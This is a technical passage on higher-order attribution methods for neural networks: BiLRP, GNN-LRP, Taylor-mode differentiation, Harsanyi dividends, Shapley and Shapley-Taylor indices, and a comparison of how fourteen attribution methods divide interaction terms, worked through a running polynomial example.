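For some questions, even the simplest useful answer consists of pairs. If a network judges two photographs to be similar, the explanation has to say which part of one matches which part of the other. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, consider models that turn each input into a list of h numbers, φ(x), and measure similarity by the dot product

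y(x, x′) = Σₘ φₘ(x)φₘ(x′).

Eberle and colleagues expand the similarity y at a point close to zero for both inputs. In a ReLU network without biases, the constant and first-order terms vanish there, and the terms that pair a feature of x with a feature of x′ account for the whole similarity. Each coefficient is a product of two first derivatives, one from each copy of the network, so the method needs no smoothing even though ReLU's second derivatives are zero. They call this baseline Hessian × Product and note that Integrated Hessians reduces to it for these models.

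BiLRP follows deep Taylor decomposition and replaces the single expansion with one per pair of neurons. It treats the relevance of a pair of ReLU neurons, one from each copy of the network, as the product of their activations times a constant, and expands this product at a point where both activations reach zero. The first-order terms vanish because each contains one of the activations as a factor, which is zero at that point. The second-order terms pass the relevance down to pairs of neurons in the layer below.

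The rule factorizes, which avoids storing a score for every pair of neurons, an impractical task in a large network. One can run ordinary LRP once for each of the h outputs on each input, multiply each score for one input by each score for the other, and add the products over the outputs. For example, a single output neuron with weights (2, −0.5) has activations 1 and 2 on the inputs x = (1, 2) and x′ = (1, 0), so the similarity is 2. The γ-rule with γ = 1 gives the scores (1.33, −0.33) for x and (2, 0) for x′. The score is then 2.67 for the pair x₁ and x′₁, −0.67 for the pair x₂ and x′₁, and 0 for the other two pairs. With γ = 0, BiLRP becomes Hessian × Product, and the two nonzero scores are 4 and −2.

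Eberle and colleagues first tested the method on a network trained to count matches between two sequences of six digits, a task where the correct pairs are known. Hessian × Product found most of the matches but added false negative scores. BiLRP with γ = 0.09 removed much of this error, and the best γ was small but not zero.

Eberle and colleagues then explained similarities computed by VGG-16, an image classifier. In one pair of pictures, each showing a large animal, the similarity came mainly from a small white calf at the edge of the first. For faces, similarity in the last feature layer (layer 31) depended on little more than the eyes or nose, while similarity in layer 17 depended on more of the face. They suspected that the last layer had discarded too much information to identify people well, and tested this by training a simple classifier on each layer. On a collection of faces from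 605 people, accuracy was 62% with layer 17 and 19% with layer 31. This is stronger evidence than a plausible heatmap, because the explanation led to a prediction that could have failed.

*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, reports that Vasileiou and Eberle extended BiLRP to text encoders in 2024. It also mentions a closely related method, integrated Jacobians, which multiplies two tables of derivatives in the same way but computes each table by averaging derivatives along a line.

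### GNN-LRP: scoring walks through a graph

Graph neural networks process data made up of linked nodes, such as the atoms in a molecule. In each layer, every node collects numbers from its neighbours, weighted by the strength of the links, and transforms them, so the link strengths enter the calculation once per layer. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) expands the output in the link strengths instead of the node features. If the network has T layers, no biases and only ReLU-like activations, the output is a piecewise polynomial of degree T in the link strengths. As the expansion point approaches zero along the line from the input, all orders except T vanish. Each remaining term contains T links, counting repeats.

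Computing T-th derivatives directly would be impractical for a deep network. Schnake and colleagues therefore give each layer its own copy of the links. The output is then linear in each copy, and a chain of first-order steps yields the same terms. The chain also records the order in which information passes through the links, so each score belongs to a walk, a sequence of nodes from the first layer to the last.

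In a small example, two nodes, A and B, are joined by a link of strength 0.5. Each also has a link of strength 1 to itself and starts with value 1. After one layer, both have value 1.5, and after two layers B has 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. To explain B's final value, we first divide it between the last links: 0.75 came from A and 1.5 from B itself. We then divide each part between the links before it. The walk A→A→B receives 0.5, B→A→B receives 0.25, A→B→B receives 0.5 and B→B→B receives 1. Adding up the walks by starting node gives the nodes' first-order scores, 1 for A and 1.25 for B.

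This version amounts to repeated gradient × input. GNN-LRP instead uses an LRP rule at each step, usually the γ-rule, so the result no longer equals a T-th-order Taylor expansion. Its justification comes from deep Taylor decomposition, which assumes that each relevance is an activation times a nearly constant factor. Sixt and Landgraf's objections to that assumption apply here too.

To test the scores, Schnake and colleagues added nodes to an empty graph in the order that should raise the output fastest, and removed nodes from the full graph in the order that should change the output least. They averaged the output, or the change in output, over the whole process. The table compares node scores with walk scores for VGG-16, treated as a graph of 14 × 14 image locations, and for a graph network trained to distinguish two kinds of artificial graph.

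| Network and task | Nodes, gradient × input | Nodes, LRP | Walks, gradient × input | Walks, LRP | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, adding (higher is better) | 9.46 | 13.18 | 12.03 | 14.04 | 7.90 |
| VGG-16, removing (lower is better) | 10.02 | 6.67 | 7.78 | 6.05 | 11.47 |
| Artificial graphs, adding | 2.00 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.72 | 0.75 |
| Artificial graphs, removing | 2.36 | 2.55 | 2.20 | 1.93 | 3.39 |

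Walks scored with LRP did best in all four rows. But on VGG-16, LRP on single nodes beat gradient × input on walks, so the choice of rule mattered more than the higher order. For SchNet, a network that predicts molecular properties, the two rules are equivalent, so any difference comes from using walks. The gain was negligible for a molecule's energy (10.47 against 10.39 when adding nodes) and larger for its dipole moment (1.09 against 0.87). On film reviews, GNNExplainer, which searches for the most important links, did slightly better than GNN-LRP at adding words and slightly worse at removing them.

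A full explanation needs one backward pass per walk. With three layers and 20 nodes that are all connected, there are 20⁴ = 160,000 walks. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong et al., 2022) avoids listing them to compute the total for part of the graph, by building up the sum over walks layer by layer. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2023) replaces the sums with maxima to find the most relevant walks, which reduces the search from exponential to polynomial time. The search is exact for walks between single neurons and approximate for walks between nodes. It also works for ordinary feed-forward networks.

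### The cost of higher derivatives

These methods use the structure of similarity models and graph networks to avoid computing high-order derivatives. For a general network, the simplest approach is nested automatic differentiation, in which software derives a program for the gradient, then differentiates that program, and so on. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate in *HOPE* that the calculation doubles in length with each order. With p inputs there are also pᵏ derivatives of order k, so the total work up to order n grows like (2p)ⁿ.

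At second order, one can often avoid computing the whole Hessian. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes only a few times as much computation as a gradient. With the vector x − x̃, the product gives each feature's total from the second-order terms, but doesn't show which other features it interacted with. Scoring every pair still requires all the off-diagonal entries.

Taylor-mode differentiation is more efficient at high orders because its work grows roughly with the square of the order instead of doubling with each additional order. It replaces each number in the network with the first few coefficients of a series and combines these coefficients at every operation. In the running example, we move from the origin to the input by setting x₁ = t and x₂ = 2t. Then x₂² becomes 4t², x₁x₂² becomes 4t³, and the output is 2t + 4t³. A single pass gives the contributions of 2 at first order and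 4 at third order. But each pass covers only one direction, so separating the features' contributions requires many passes.

HOPE works backwards through the network and updates all orders together. Xiao and colleagues compared it with Autograd, a standard tool for nested differentiation, on ten-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer and on a classifier of handwritten digits.

| Inputs | Order | HOPE | Autograd |
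|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.19 s | 5.4 s |
| 2 | 7 | 0.12 s | 32 s |
| 3 | 6 | 0.10 s | 60 s |
| 3 | 10 | 0.71 s | out of memory |
| 784, own terms only | 6 | 0.05 s | 1,129 s |
| 784, own terms only | 10 | 0.10 s | out of memory |

HOPE's speed is less impressive than it looks because the method leaves out some derivatives. For the 784-pixel images, it computed only derivatives with respect to one pixel at a time, so the result contains no interactions between pixels. In the ten-layer networks, it is faster than Autograd partly because its published rule omits the mixed derivatives between different hidden units. These are zero in a network with one hidden layer, but generally not in a deeper one. For example, if two units each copy the input x and a unit in the next layer squares their sum, the output is 4x², whose second derivative is 8, but the rule gives 4.

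When the derivatives are accurate, a short polynomial can describe a simple network well. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on the function (x₁² + x₂)/2 and expanded the network at three points. The coefficients of x₁² were between 0.50 and 0.55 and those of x₂ between 0.45 and 0.51, close to the true value of 0.5.

Computing the terms quickly does not make the series converge. Xiao and colleagues drew the weights of a five-layer network, 512 units wide, at random between −w₀/512 and w₀/512. With w₀ = 1, the tenth derivative was 0.14 times the first. With w₀ = 10, it was 7.3 billion times the first. Even after dividing by 10!, the tenth-order term at a distance of 1 from the expansion point is about 2,000 times the first-order term. These figures are approximate because some derivatives were omitted, but the growth is too large to depend on them. A common default in deep-learning software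 draws weights for a layer of this width between −1/√512 and 1/√512, which corresponds to w₀ ≈ 23.

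## Orders counted by masking inputs

Masking makes it possible to measure interactions without derivatives. One runs the network on copies of the input in which some features keep their values and the rest take their baseline values, and then compares the outputs. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S keep their values. For the running example, f = 2x₁ + x₁x₂² at (1, 2) with a zero baseline, four runs cover every case:

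v(∅) = f(0, 0) = 0, v({1}) = f(1, 0) = 2, v({2}) = f(0, 2) = 0, v({1, 2}) = f(1, 2) = 6.

### The Harsanyi dividend

On its own, x₁ adds 2 to the baseline output and x₂ adds nothing. Together they add 6, so 6 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 4 units appear only when both are present. This is the pair's Harsanyi dividend, named after the game theorist John Harsanyi, who used it in 1963 to study how players share the gains from cooperation. For any set S,

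D(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T),

where T runs over all subsets of S, including S itself and the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The alternating signs remove whatever the smaller sets already account for. For three features, one takes the output with all three present, subtracts the outputs for the three pairs, adds those for the three single features and subtracts the baseline output.

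Conversely, the dividends of all the subsets of T add up to v(T). According to Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, they are the only numbers with this property. The dividends therefore reproduce the network's output for every masked version of the input. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, count this among the reasons to regard the dividends as faithful descriptions of the network's inference patterns. This is weak support, because the formula converts any function's 2ⁿ outputs into 2ⁿ dividends that reproduce them. The dividends simplify the network only if most of them are close to zero.

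### The Shapley value

To get one score per feature, each dividend must be split among the features in its set. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, does this indirectly. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is restored, taken over all orders of restoring the features one at a time. In the running example, restoring x₁ first gives 2 to x₁ and 4 to x₂, while restoring x₂ first gives 0 to x₂ and 6 to x₁. The averages are 4 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

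An equal division of every dividend yields the same scores:

φᵢ = Σ_{S∋i} D(S)/|S|.

Here x₁ receives 2 + 4/2 = 4 and x₂ receives 0 + 4/2 = 2. The split is equal because a set's dividend goes to whichever of its features comes last, and each feature comes last in equally many orderings. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, which require scores to be complete, linear in the model, equal for features that have the same effect in every combination, and zero for a feature that never has an effect.

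### Dividends as sums of Taylor terms

In the running example, the dividends of x₁ and of the pair equal the two terms of the polynomial, 2x₁ and x₁x₂². The same holds for any function whose Taylor series at the baseline converges to it. Each feature in a term enters as a power of its difference from the baseline, and masking the feature makes that difference zero. A term therefore vanishes if the mask covers any of its features, and otherwise keeps its full value. So v(S) is the sum of all terms whose features lie within S.

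Let J(T) be the sum of all terms that contain exactly the features in T. Then v(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} J(T) for every set S. Only the dividends satisfy these equations, so D(T) = J(T). Fumagalli and colleagues state this as a theorem, and *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) groups the Taylor terms in the same way.

The series has to converge to f at the input and at all its masked versions. Softplus is analytic, but its series has a limited radius of convergence, which may not reach from the baseline to the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) therefore assume too much in *Distributing Synergy Functions* when they take the series to converge for every analytic function, which would include networks with sigmoid or softplus activations.

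The dividends exist even where the equality fails. For example, the Taylor series of max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (0, 0) has no interaction term, but the pair has a dividend of 1 at (1, 1).

The equality also shows that terms are grouped into dividends by the number of features they involve, not by their degree. A pair's dividend combines terms such as x₁x₂, x₁x₂² and x₁³x₂, which masking cannot separate because it uses only two values of each feature. These terms can even cancel. For x₁x₂ − x₁²x₂², the pair's dividend is zero at (1, 1), although the two features interact at nearly every other input. Degree does limit the number of features that can interact, since a polynomial of degree 3 cannot contain an interaction among four features.

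### Synergy functions and the Shapley–Taylor index

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn treat each dividend as a function of the input x and call it a synergy function. In the running example, the synergy functions are 2x₁ for the first feature and x₁x₂² for the pair. A synergy function is zero whenever any of its features has its baseline value.

They prove that synergy functions are the only way to assign an interaction to every set of features under four conditions:

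- The interactions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.
- A set has no interaction if it contains a feature that never affects the output.
- Adding a function in which a set has no interaction leaves that set's interaction unchanged.
- A set has no interaction if the output stays constant whenever all the features outside the set have their baseline values.

The last condition counts a feature as absent when it has its baseline value. The theorem therefore gives a unique answer for each baseline, but it doesn't help with choosing the baseline.

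A complete list of synergies is too long to read when there are many features. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) shortens it by setting a maximum interaction size k. Suppose that each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, and let g(p) be the expected output. In the running example, x₁ is present with probability p and both features are present with probability p², so g(p) = 2p + 4p². In general, g(p) is a power series in which the coefficient of pʲ is the sum of all dividends of size j.

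If one stops this series before order k, Taylor's theorem expresses the remainder as an integral. The Shapley–Taylor index gives every set smaller than k its dividend and divides the remainder among the sets of exactly k features. Each such set S receives

∫₀¹ k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ Δ_S(p) dp,

where Δ_S(p) is the expected interaction of S when every other feature is present with probability p. The result is that each dividend of a larger set goes in equal parts to its subsets of size k. For k = 1, the index is the Shapley value. In the running example, Δ for x₁ is 2 + 4p, and its integral is again 4.

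A majority vote among three features shows the effect of the last term. The output is 1 if at least two features are present and 0 otherwise. Each pair has a dividend of 1, and the triple has a dividend of 1 − 3 = −2. With k = 2, each pair receives 1 − ⅔ = ⅓, and the three scores add up to the output of 1. The older Shapley interaction index adds half of the triple's −2 to each pair, which leaves every pair with zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this misleading for a function that consists entirely of interactions.

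They also applied their index to a network that rates film reviews. In a review that said fans "won't be disappointed", the interaction that captured the negation accounted for 0.778 of the total change in output. To limit the computation, they first selected a few influential words with another attribution method, so they could miss an interaction between words that have little influence separately.

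### Averaging over data instead of fixing a baseline

Functional ANOVA, a statistical method developed to divide a function's variance among its inputs, uses the same subtractions but replaces the single baseline with an average over data. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish two ways of averaging. The marginal version draws the missing features from the whole dataset, while the conditional version draws them only from cases that match the input on the features still present.

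The choice between the marginal and conditional versions can reverse the sign of an interaction. Suppose half the data in the running example are (0, 0) and half are (1, 2). The marginal version calculates v({1}) by combining x₁ = 1 with both values of x₂ and averaging the outputs, 2 and 6, which gives 4. The conditional version uses only x₂ = 2, the one value that occurs with x₁ = 1, and gives 6.

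| Missing features | Constant | x₁ | x₂ | Pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to the baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Marginal average | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Conditional average | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 6 |

In the last row, the interaction is negative because either feature reveals the other, so the second adds no information. The conditional version therefore describes the data as much as the function, and it can find interactions even in a linear model if the features are correlated. The marginal version avoids this, but it runs the model on combinations such as (1, 0) that never occur in the data. The two versions agree if the features are independent. The equality with Taylor terms applies to the first row, where the missing features have a fixed baseline.

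### Orders of influence and a series for the loss

Masking can also start from the complete input. *Influence Decompositions For Neural Network Attribution* (Reing et al., 2021) defines orders of influence by the number of inputs perturbed together to change the predicted class. For instance, a classifier might recognize a cat by its ears or its tail. If both are visible, hiding either one leaves the prediction unchanged, but hiding both changes it. A method that perturbs one feature at a time would therefore miss the influence of both. Reing and colleagues found that their approach correctly identified such higher-order effects in artificial examples, and they compared it with existing methods on MNIST and ImageNet networks. Because their orders depend on whether the class changes, they do not divide up the output as dividends do.

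Keevers (2020), in *A Power Series Expansion of Feature Importance*, a report for Australia's Department of Defence, expands a model's expected error instead of its output:

E[L] = V_∅ + Σᵢ VᵢIᵢ + Σ_{i<j} VᵢⱼIᵢIⱼ + …

L is the loss, a measure of error, and Iᵢ is 1 if feature i is available and 0 if it is missing. No higher powers of Iᵢ occur, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. The coefficients have the same structure as Harsanyi dividends, with the loss in place of the output.

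Keevers gives three cases with identical Shapley values. Each has two yes-or-no features and a class to predict, and the table lists the gain in accuracy over guessing. In the first two cases, the class is "yes" if exactly one feature is "yes".

| Case | x₁ | x₂ | Pair | Shapley value of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one "yes", features independent | 0 | 0 | ½ | ¼ |
| Exactly one "yes", features correlated | ¼ | ¼ | 0 | ¼ |
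| Both features equal the class | ½ | ½ | −½ | ¼ |

Someone deciding which data to collect would need both features in the first case but only one in the third, and the Shapley values do not show this.

The series can also save computation. If features interact only in pairs, Keevers's method needs n² + 1 evaluations, or 901 for 30 features, compared with over a billion for all the subsets. One has to know in advance that there are no larger interactions, because the method would otherwise attribute their effects to pairs. Keevers also acknowledges that masking is arbitrary. In the sentence "the car is red", one could delete "red" or replace it with a star, and there is no obvious rule for choosing.

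### Interactions measured in trained networks

Much of the evidence on real networks comes from four studies with the same corresponding author, Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, calculated the dividends of small networks trained on tables and of three image classifiers, and found that 80% to 95% of the interactions were almost zero. Ren, Gao and colleagues tested three language models on 1,000 sentences, treating ten words in each sentence as features. Of the 1,024 possible sets of words, an average of 29 in OPT-1.3B, 51 in LLaMA-7B and 30 in Aquila-7B had an interaction above 5% of the strongest one. Interactions among many words were usually close to zero. These language models date from 2022 and 2023, and current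 models handle prompts far longer than ten words, so the counts may not apply to them.

The counts also don't show how much of the output the strong interactions explain. If the other 970 or so interactions averaged 1% of the strongest one's size and had the same sign, their sum would be almost ten times as large as the strongest interaction.

Ren, Gao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of strong interactions, under three conditions. No interaction can exceed a certain size, the average output must not fall as one unmasks more words, and masking must not reduce the average output too steeply. Between 84.5% and 89.9% of the sentences met the second condition, depending on the model. The limit averaged 184 to 293 interactions, several times the measured numbers. It does not apply to tasks such as deciding whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, where every input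 matters.

Another exception is a network that recognizes the sky if at least one of many patches is blue. With ten patches, this simple rule has 1,023 nonzero dividends, each equal to 1 or −1. Later studies by the group therefore add OR interactions, which take effect when any feature in a set is present. They split the output for each masked input into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that minimizes the total size of the interactions, so some of the sparsity in these studies comes from the fitting procedure.

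Ren, Zhang and colleagues tracked the interactions during training in image classifiers, BERT language models and a network for three-dimensional shapes. For images, they used ten random patches of each image as features. They counted an interaction if it exceeded 3% of the average difference between the full and the fully masked output. Before training, most of the interaction strength was at middle sizes. In the first phase of training, the middle-sized and large interactions faded and small ones became dominant. In the second phase, the network learned progressively larger interactions. This phase began at about the time the gap between training and test error started to grow, a sign of overfitting.

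Zhou and colleagues found a related pattern in trained networks. Averaged over many examples, interactions among few features were more alike in the training and test data than interactions among many. But strong interactions were most numerous at middle sizes, which seems to conflict with the dominance of small ones. This apparent conflict arises partly because they counted interactions instead of adding up their strengths, and more interactions are possible at middle sizes. For example, ten features form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one.

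In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that interactions that generalize to new data are mostly small, with fewer at each larger size. Those that do not generalize, they claim, have a spindle-shaped distribution that peaks at middle sizes. As evidence, they continued training several image classifiers and a BERT model until the models overfitted, and the change in interaction strength was spindle-shaped. They also added random noise to the weights of three trained image classifiers and, separately, adversarial perturbations to the images. The new interactions had the same shape, and more noise made them stronger.

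The way dividends are calculated suggests a simpler explanation for the spindle. A dividend of size s combines 2ˢ outputs, so independent noise of variance σ² in each output gives the dividend a noise variance of 2ˢσ², as Ren, Zhang and colleagues prove. Multiplying the standard deviation of the noise by the number of sets of each size gives a distribution that peaks at size six for ten features. Noise alone would therefore produce a spindle, even if the network had learned no patterns. The experiments with added noise also depend on the assumption that the new interactions do not generalize. A more direct test would check whether each new interaction recurs in the test data.

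The measurements also depend on the values that replace masked features. Zhou and colleagues usually use a feature's average over the dataset, and Cheng and colleagues use the average color of all the images. In the running example, changing the baseline of x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the pair's dividend from 4 to 3 and raises that of x₁ from 2 to 3. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their two distributions describe only a general trend. A small interaction may fail to generalize and a middle-sized one may succeed, so size alone doesn't determine whether to trust an interaction in a particular explanation.

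## How attribution methods share out the terms

A joint term depends on several features, but a heatmap needs one number per feature, so turning a series into attribution scores requires a rule for dividing each joint term among its features. In the running example, f = 2x₁ + x₁x₂² at (1, 2) with a zero baseline, x₁ has an own term of 2, and the two features have a joint term of 4. If x₁ receives a fraction w of the joint term and x₂ receives the rest, the scores are 2 + 4w and 4 − 4w. These add up to 6 for every w, so the function and completeness don't determine w, and the attribution method has to specify it.

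### Fourteen methods as weighted sums

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, worked out these fractions for fourteen methods. They expand the network at the baseline and write the score of feature i as

aᵢ = Σ_κ wᵢ(κ) I(κ).

Here κ lists the powers of the features in a term, I(κ) is the value of that term at the input, and wᵢ(κ) is the fraction of that value assigned to feature i. For x₁x₂², κ is (1, 2). The table gives the weights they derive.

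| Method | Own terms given to feature i | Joint terms given to feature i |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, Deep SHAP | all of its own | an equal share of each term that contains i |
| Integrated gradients, expected gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale | all of its own | a share equal to the power of i divided by the order of the term |
| Occlusion of one feature, prediction difference | all of its own | the whole of each term that contains i |
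| Occlusion of a patch | those of every pixel in the patch | the whole of each term that contains any pixel in the patch |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | all of its own | a share by powers among inputs that push the same way; terms that mix both directions go half to each side |
| Deep Taylor, αβ-rule | its own, times a constant | a share by powers among inputs of the same sign, plus part of the terms among inputs of the opposite sign |
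| Gradient × input, ε-rule, Grad-CAM | the first-order term only | none |

Some of these methods are variants of others. Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines, and prediction difference does the same with occlusion. Deep SHAP applies the Shapley value layer by layer, and DeepLIFT passes back each neuron's difference from its baseline activation. Grad-CAM scores locations in a convolutional layer instead of pixels. The row for deep Taylor decomposition describes only inputs with positive contributions, since the others receive no attribution.

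Deng and colleagues illustrate the weights with a classifier that recognizes a study room by the formula 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each object counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. With all three objects present, the output is 5. The Shapley value gives the book 3⅔ and the desk and lamp ⅔ each. Occlusion gives the book 5 and the others 2 each, for a total of 9. Integrated gradients gives the same values as the Shapley value here because every object in the joint term is raised to the same power.

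In the running example, x₂ has twice the power of x₁, so the two methods differ:

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 2 + ⅓ · 4 = 3.33 | ⅔ · 4 = 2.67 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 2 + ½ · 4 = 4 | ½ · 4 = 2 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 2 + 4 = 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Gradient × input | 6 · 1 = 6 | 4 · 2 = 8 | 14 |

Only integrated gradients and the Shapley value give scores that add up to the output of 6. Occlusion counts the joint term twice, so its scores add up to 4 more than the output and can't be read as shares of it. Each occlusion score still has a clear meaning, which is how far the output falls when that feature alone is removed.

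Deng and colleagues also write the scores in a shorter form, multiplying each feature set's Harsanyi dividend by a single weight. This does not always work for integrated gradients. For example, the two terms of x₁x₂² − x₁²x₂ cancel at (1, 1), so the pair's dividend is zero, and so is any multiple of it. But integrated gradients gives x₁ a third of the first term and two thirds of the second, so x₁ scores −⅓ and x₂ scores ⅓. A description of integrated gradients therefore has to keep the terms separate.

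### The rule for integrated gradients

The shares in the table follow from a short calculation. Let M be a single term, c·h₁^m₁ ⋯ hₙ^mₙ, where hᵢ is the difference between input and baseline, and let m = m₁ + … + mₙ be its order. At the fraction t of the way from the baseline to the input, every difference is t times its final size. Differentiating M by feature i brings down the factor mᵢ and removes one power of the difference, so the derivative times hᵢ equals mᵢ tᵐ⁻¹ M. Integrated gradients averages this along the line:

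IGᵢ = mᵢ M ∫₀¹ tᵐ⁻¹ dt = (mᵢ/m) M.

Integrated gradients divides the term x₁x₂² equally among its three factors, x₁ · x₂ · x₂, so x₁ receives 1/3 and x₂ receives 2/3. The Shapley value instead divides the term equally between the two features.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue for dividing a term in proportion to its exponents, using the extreme case x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2), where the output is 2¹⁰¹. The Shapley value gives each feature half of the output. Integrated gradients gives 100/101 to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂, which they consider much more equitable. Which split is more suitable depends on the question. Raising x₁ by 1% increases the output by 170%, while raising x₂ by 1% increases it by only 1%, so x₁ matters far more for small changes. But setting either feature to zero removes the entire output, so an equal split is reasonable for someone who wants to know what the output depends on.

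Counting factors also makes the scores depend on how a feature is encoded. Suppose that x₂ is the side of a square and we use the area, u = x₂², as the input instead, without retraining the model. The running example becomes 2x₁ + x₁u at (1, 4), and integrated gradients now gives 4 and 2 instead of 3.33 and 2.67. The Shapley value gives 4 and 2 in both cases because it uses only the outputs with each feature present or absent. Changing the scale or zero point of a unit leaves the integrated gradients scores unchanged, provided the baseline is converted too. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of a temperature in Fahrenheit and in Celsius.

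The same counting explains why Integrated Hessians, which applies integrated gradients twice, leaves part of a joint effect on the diagonal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that the method assigns 2mᵢmⱼ/m² of each term to the pair i and j, and mᵢ²/m² to feature i alone. They propose a corrected version that gives each feature and each pair its full dividend, and applies the double integral only to terms with three or more features. In the running example, the corrected scores are 2 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 4 for the pair.

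### What the uniqueness theorem proves

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the rule for single terms is enough to identify integrated gradients. It is the only attribution method for analytic functions that

- gives feature i the share mᵢ/m of each term,
- is linear, so that the scores of a sum of functions are the sums of their scores, and
- is continuous under Taylor approximation, meaning that the scores of the truncated series approach the scores of f as one adds orders.

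The proof starts with a truncated series, which is a finite sum of terms, so linearity and the sharing rule determine its scores. Continuity then determines the scores of f as the limit of the truncated series' scores. Linearity is essential because without it, the rule would determine the scores of x₁ and of x₁x₂² separately but not those of their sum. A later statement of the theorem omits linearity, which is listed only in a summary table.

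The continuity condition is too strong because the Taylor series of an analytic function may not converge at the input. For example, the series of ln(1 + x) at 0 diverges at x = 2. With a single feature, the integrated-gradients score of each truncation equals its value, so the scores diverge too, and integrated gradients violates the condition. The theorem holds for functions whose series converges throughout the range of inputs. One could extend it by replacing the Taylor polynomials with any polynomials whose values and first derivatives approach those of f everywhere in that range. Such polynomials exist for every function with continuous first derivatives, even where the Taylor series diverges.

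The theorem assumes the sharing rule, so it is also a weaker argument for integrated gradients than it may seem. A matching theorem, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn take from Grabisch, shows that the Shapley value is the only linear attribution method that divides every dividend equally. Neither theorem gives a reason to prefer the sharing rule it assumes.

Integrated gradients can also be derived from axioms that don't refer to individual terms. One of these, proportionality, requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), where the output is 64, integrated gradients gives scores of 16 and 48, in the ratio 1 to 3, while the Shapley value gives 19 and 45. Proportionality is natural if the features are sums of money that two people put into the same investment, but Lundstrom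 and Razaviyayn concede that it makes less obvious sense for a network's inputs. They think it unlikely that one attribution method is best for every purpose, and note that in cost sharing, the field both methods come from, no method has all the desirable properties.

### Three principles for a fair division

Deng and colleagues propose three principles for judging the methods. The scores should cover nearly all of the series. No feature should receive part of a term that does not contain it. The shares of each term should add up to the whole term. The table shows their verdicts.

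| Methods | Small remainder | Nothing to unrelated features | Terms fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, Deep SHAP, integrated gradients, expected gradients, both versions of DeepLIFT | yes | yes | yes |
| Occlusion of one feature, prediction difference | yes | yes | no |
| Occlusion of a patch | yes | no | no |
| Deep Taylor, αβ-rule | yes | no | yes |
| Gradient × input, ε-rule, Grad-CAM | no | yes | yes |

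These principles rule out methods with definite faults, such as patch occlusion, which credits every pixel in a patch for an interaction between one of them and a pixel outside the patch. But they do not settle the choice between the Shapley value and integrated gradients, because they require each term to be shared out in full without specifying the shares. The shares need not even lie between 0 and 1. In the running example, w = 250 gives x₁ a score of 1,002 and x₂ a score of −996. This absurd division satisfies all three principles, because the joint term goes only to its own features, the shares add up to 1 and nothing is left over.

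Deng and colleagues suggest choosing among the methods that pass by task. They argue that integrated gradients usually gives bright pixels a larger part of the interactions, so they expect the Shapley value to suit images better. Integrated gradients divides each term according to the powers of its pixels, not their values, so for x₁x₂ at (10, 1) it gives each pixel half, as the Shapley value does. A bias towards the brighter pixel can arise when a pair has several terms, because the terms with a high power of that pixel are larger. For x₁²x₂ + x₁x₂² at (10, 1), integrated gradients gives 70 and 40, while the Shapley value gives 55 and 55. How strong the bias is in a real image classifier depends on which powers occur in its series.

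Deng and colleagues also compared the principles with two existing measures of quality. On networks trained to read handwritten digits, methods that satisfy all three principles were usually better at predicting how removing square patches of the image changes the output. On two large image classifiers, VGG-16 and VGG-19, these methods were slightly better on average at placing the highest scores on the object. The patch test favours methods whose scores add up correctly, so some agreement with the principles is to be expected. The object test does not show what the network relied on, as they acknowledge.

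In the *General Taylor Framework*, an earlier version of the work, the third principle required an unbiased choice of baseline rather than full sharing. That paper also expanded the network at the input instead of the baseline.

### Where the unification breaks down

The change of expansion point made the treatment of gradient × input inconsistent. The framework defines its terms by derivatives at the baseline, but the proof for gradient × input expands the network around the input. The last row of the table of weights therefore refers to a different series from the other rows. In the running example, the first-order terms at the baseline are 2 and 0, while gradient × input gives 6 and 8.

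With a zero baseline, gradient × input differentiates each term of the series with respect to xᵢ and multiplies the result by xᵢ. This gives the original term times the exponent of xᵢ, so the weight wᵢ(κ) is κᵢ. In the running example, x₁ gets 2 + 4 = 6 and x₂ gets 2 · 4 = 8. The weights of a term add up to its order, so the method counts a third-order term three times, and the total is 2 + 3 · 4 = 14. Integrated gradients uses the same weights divided by the order. This holds wherever the series converges around the input.

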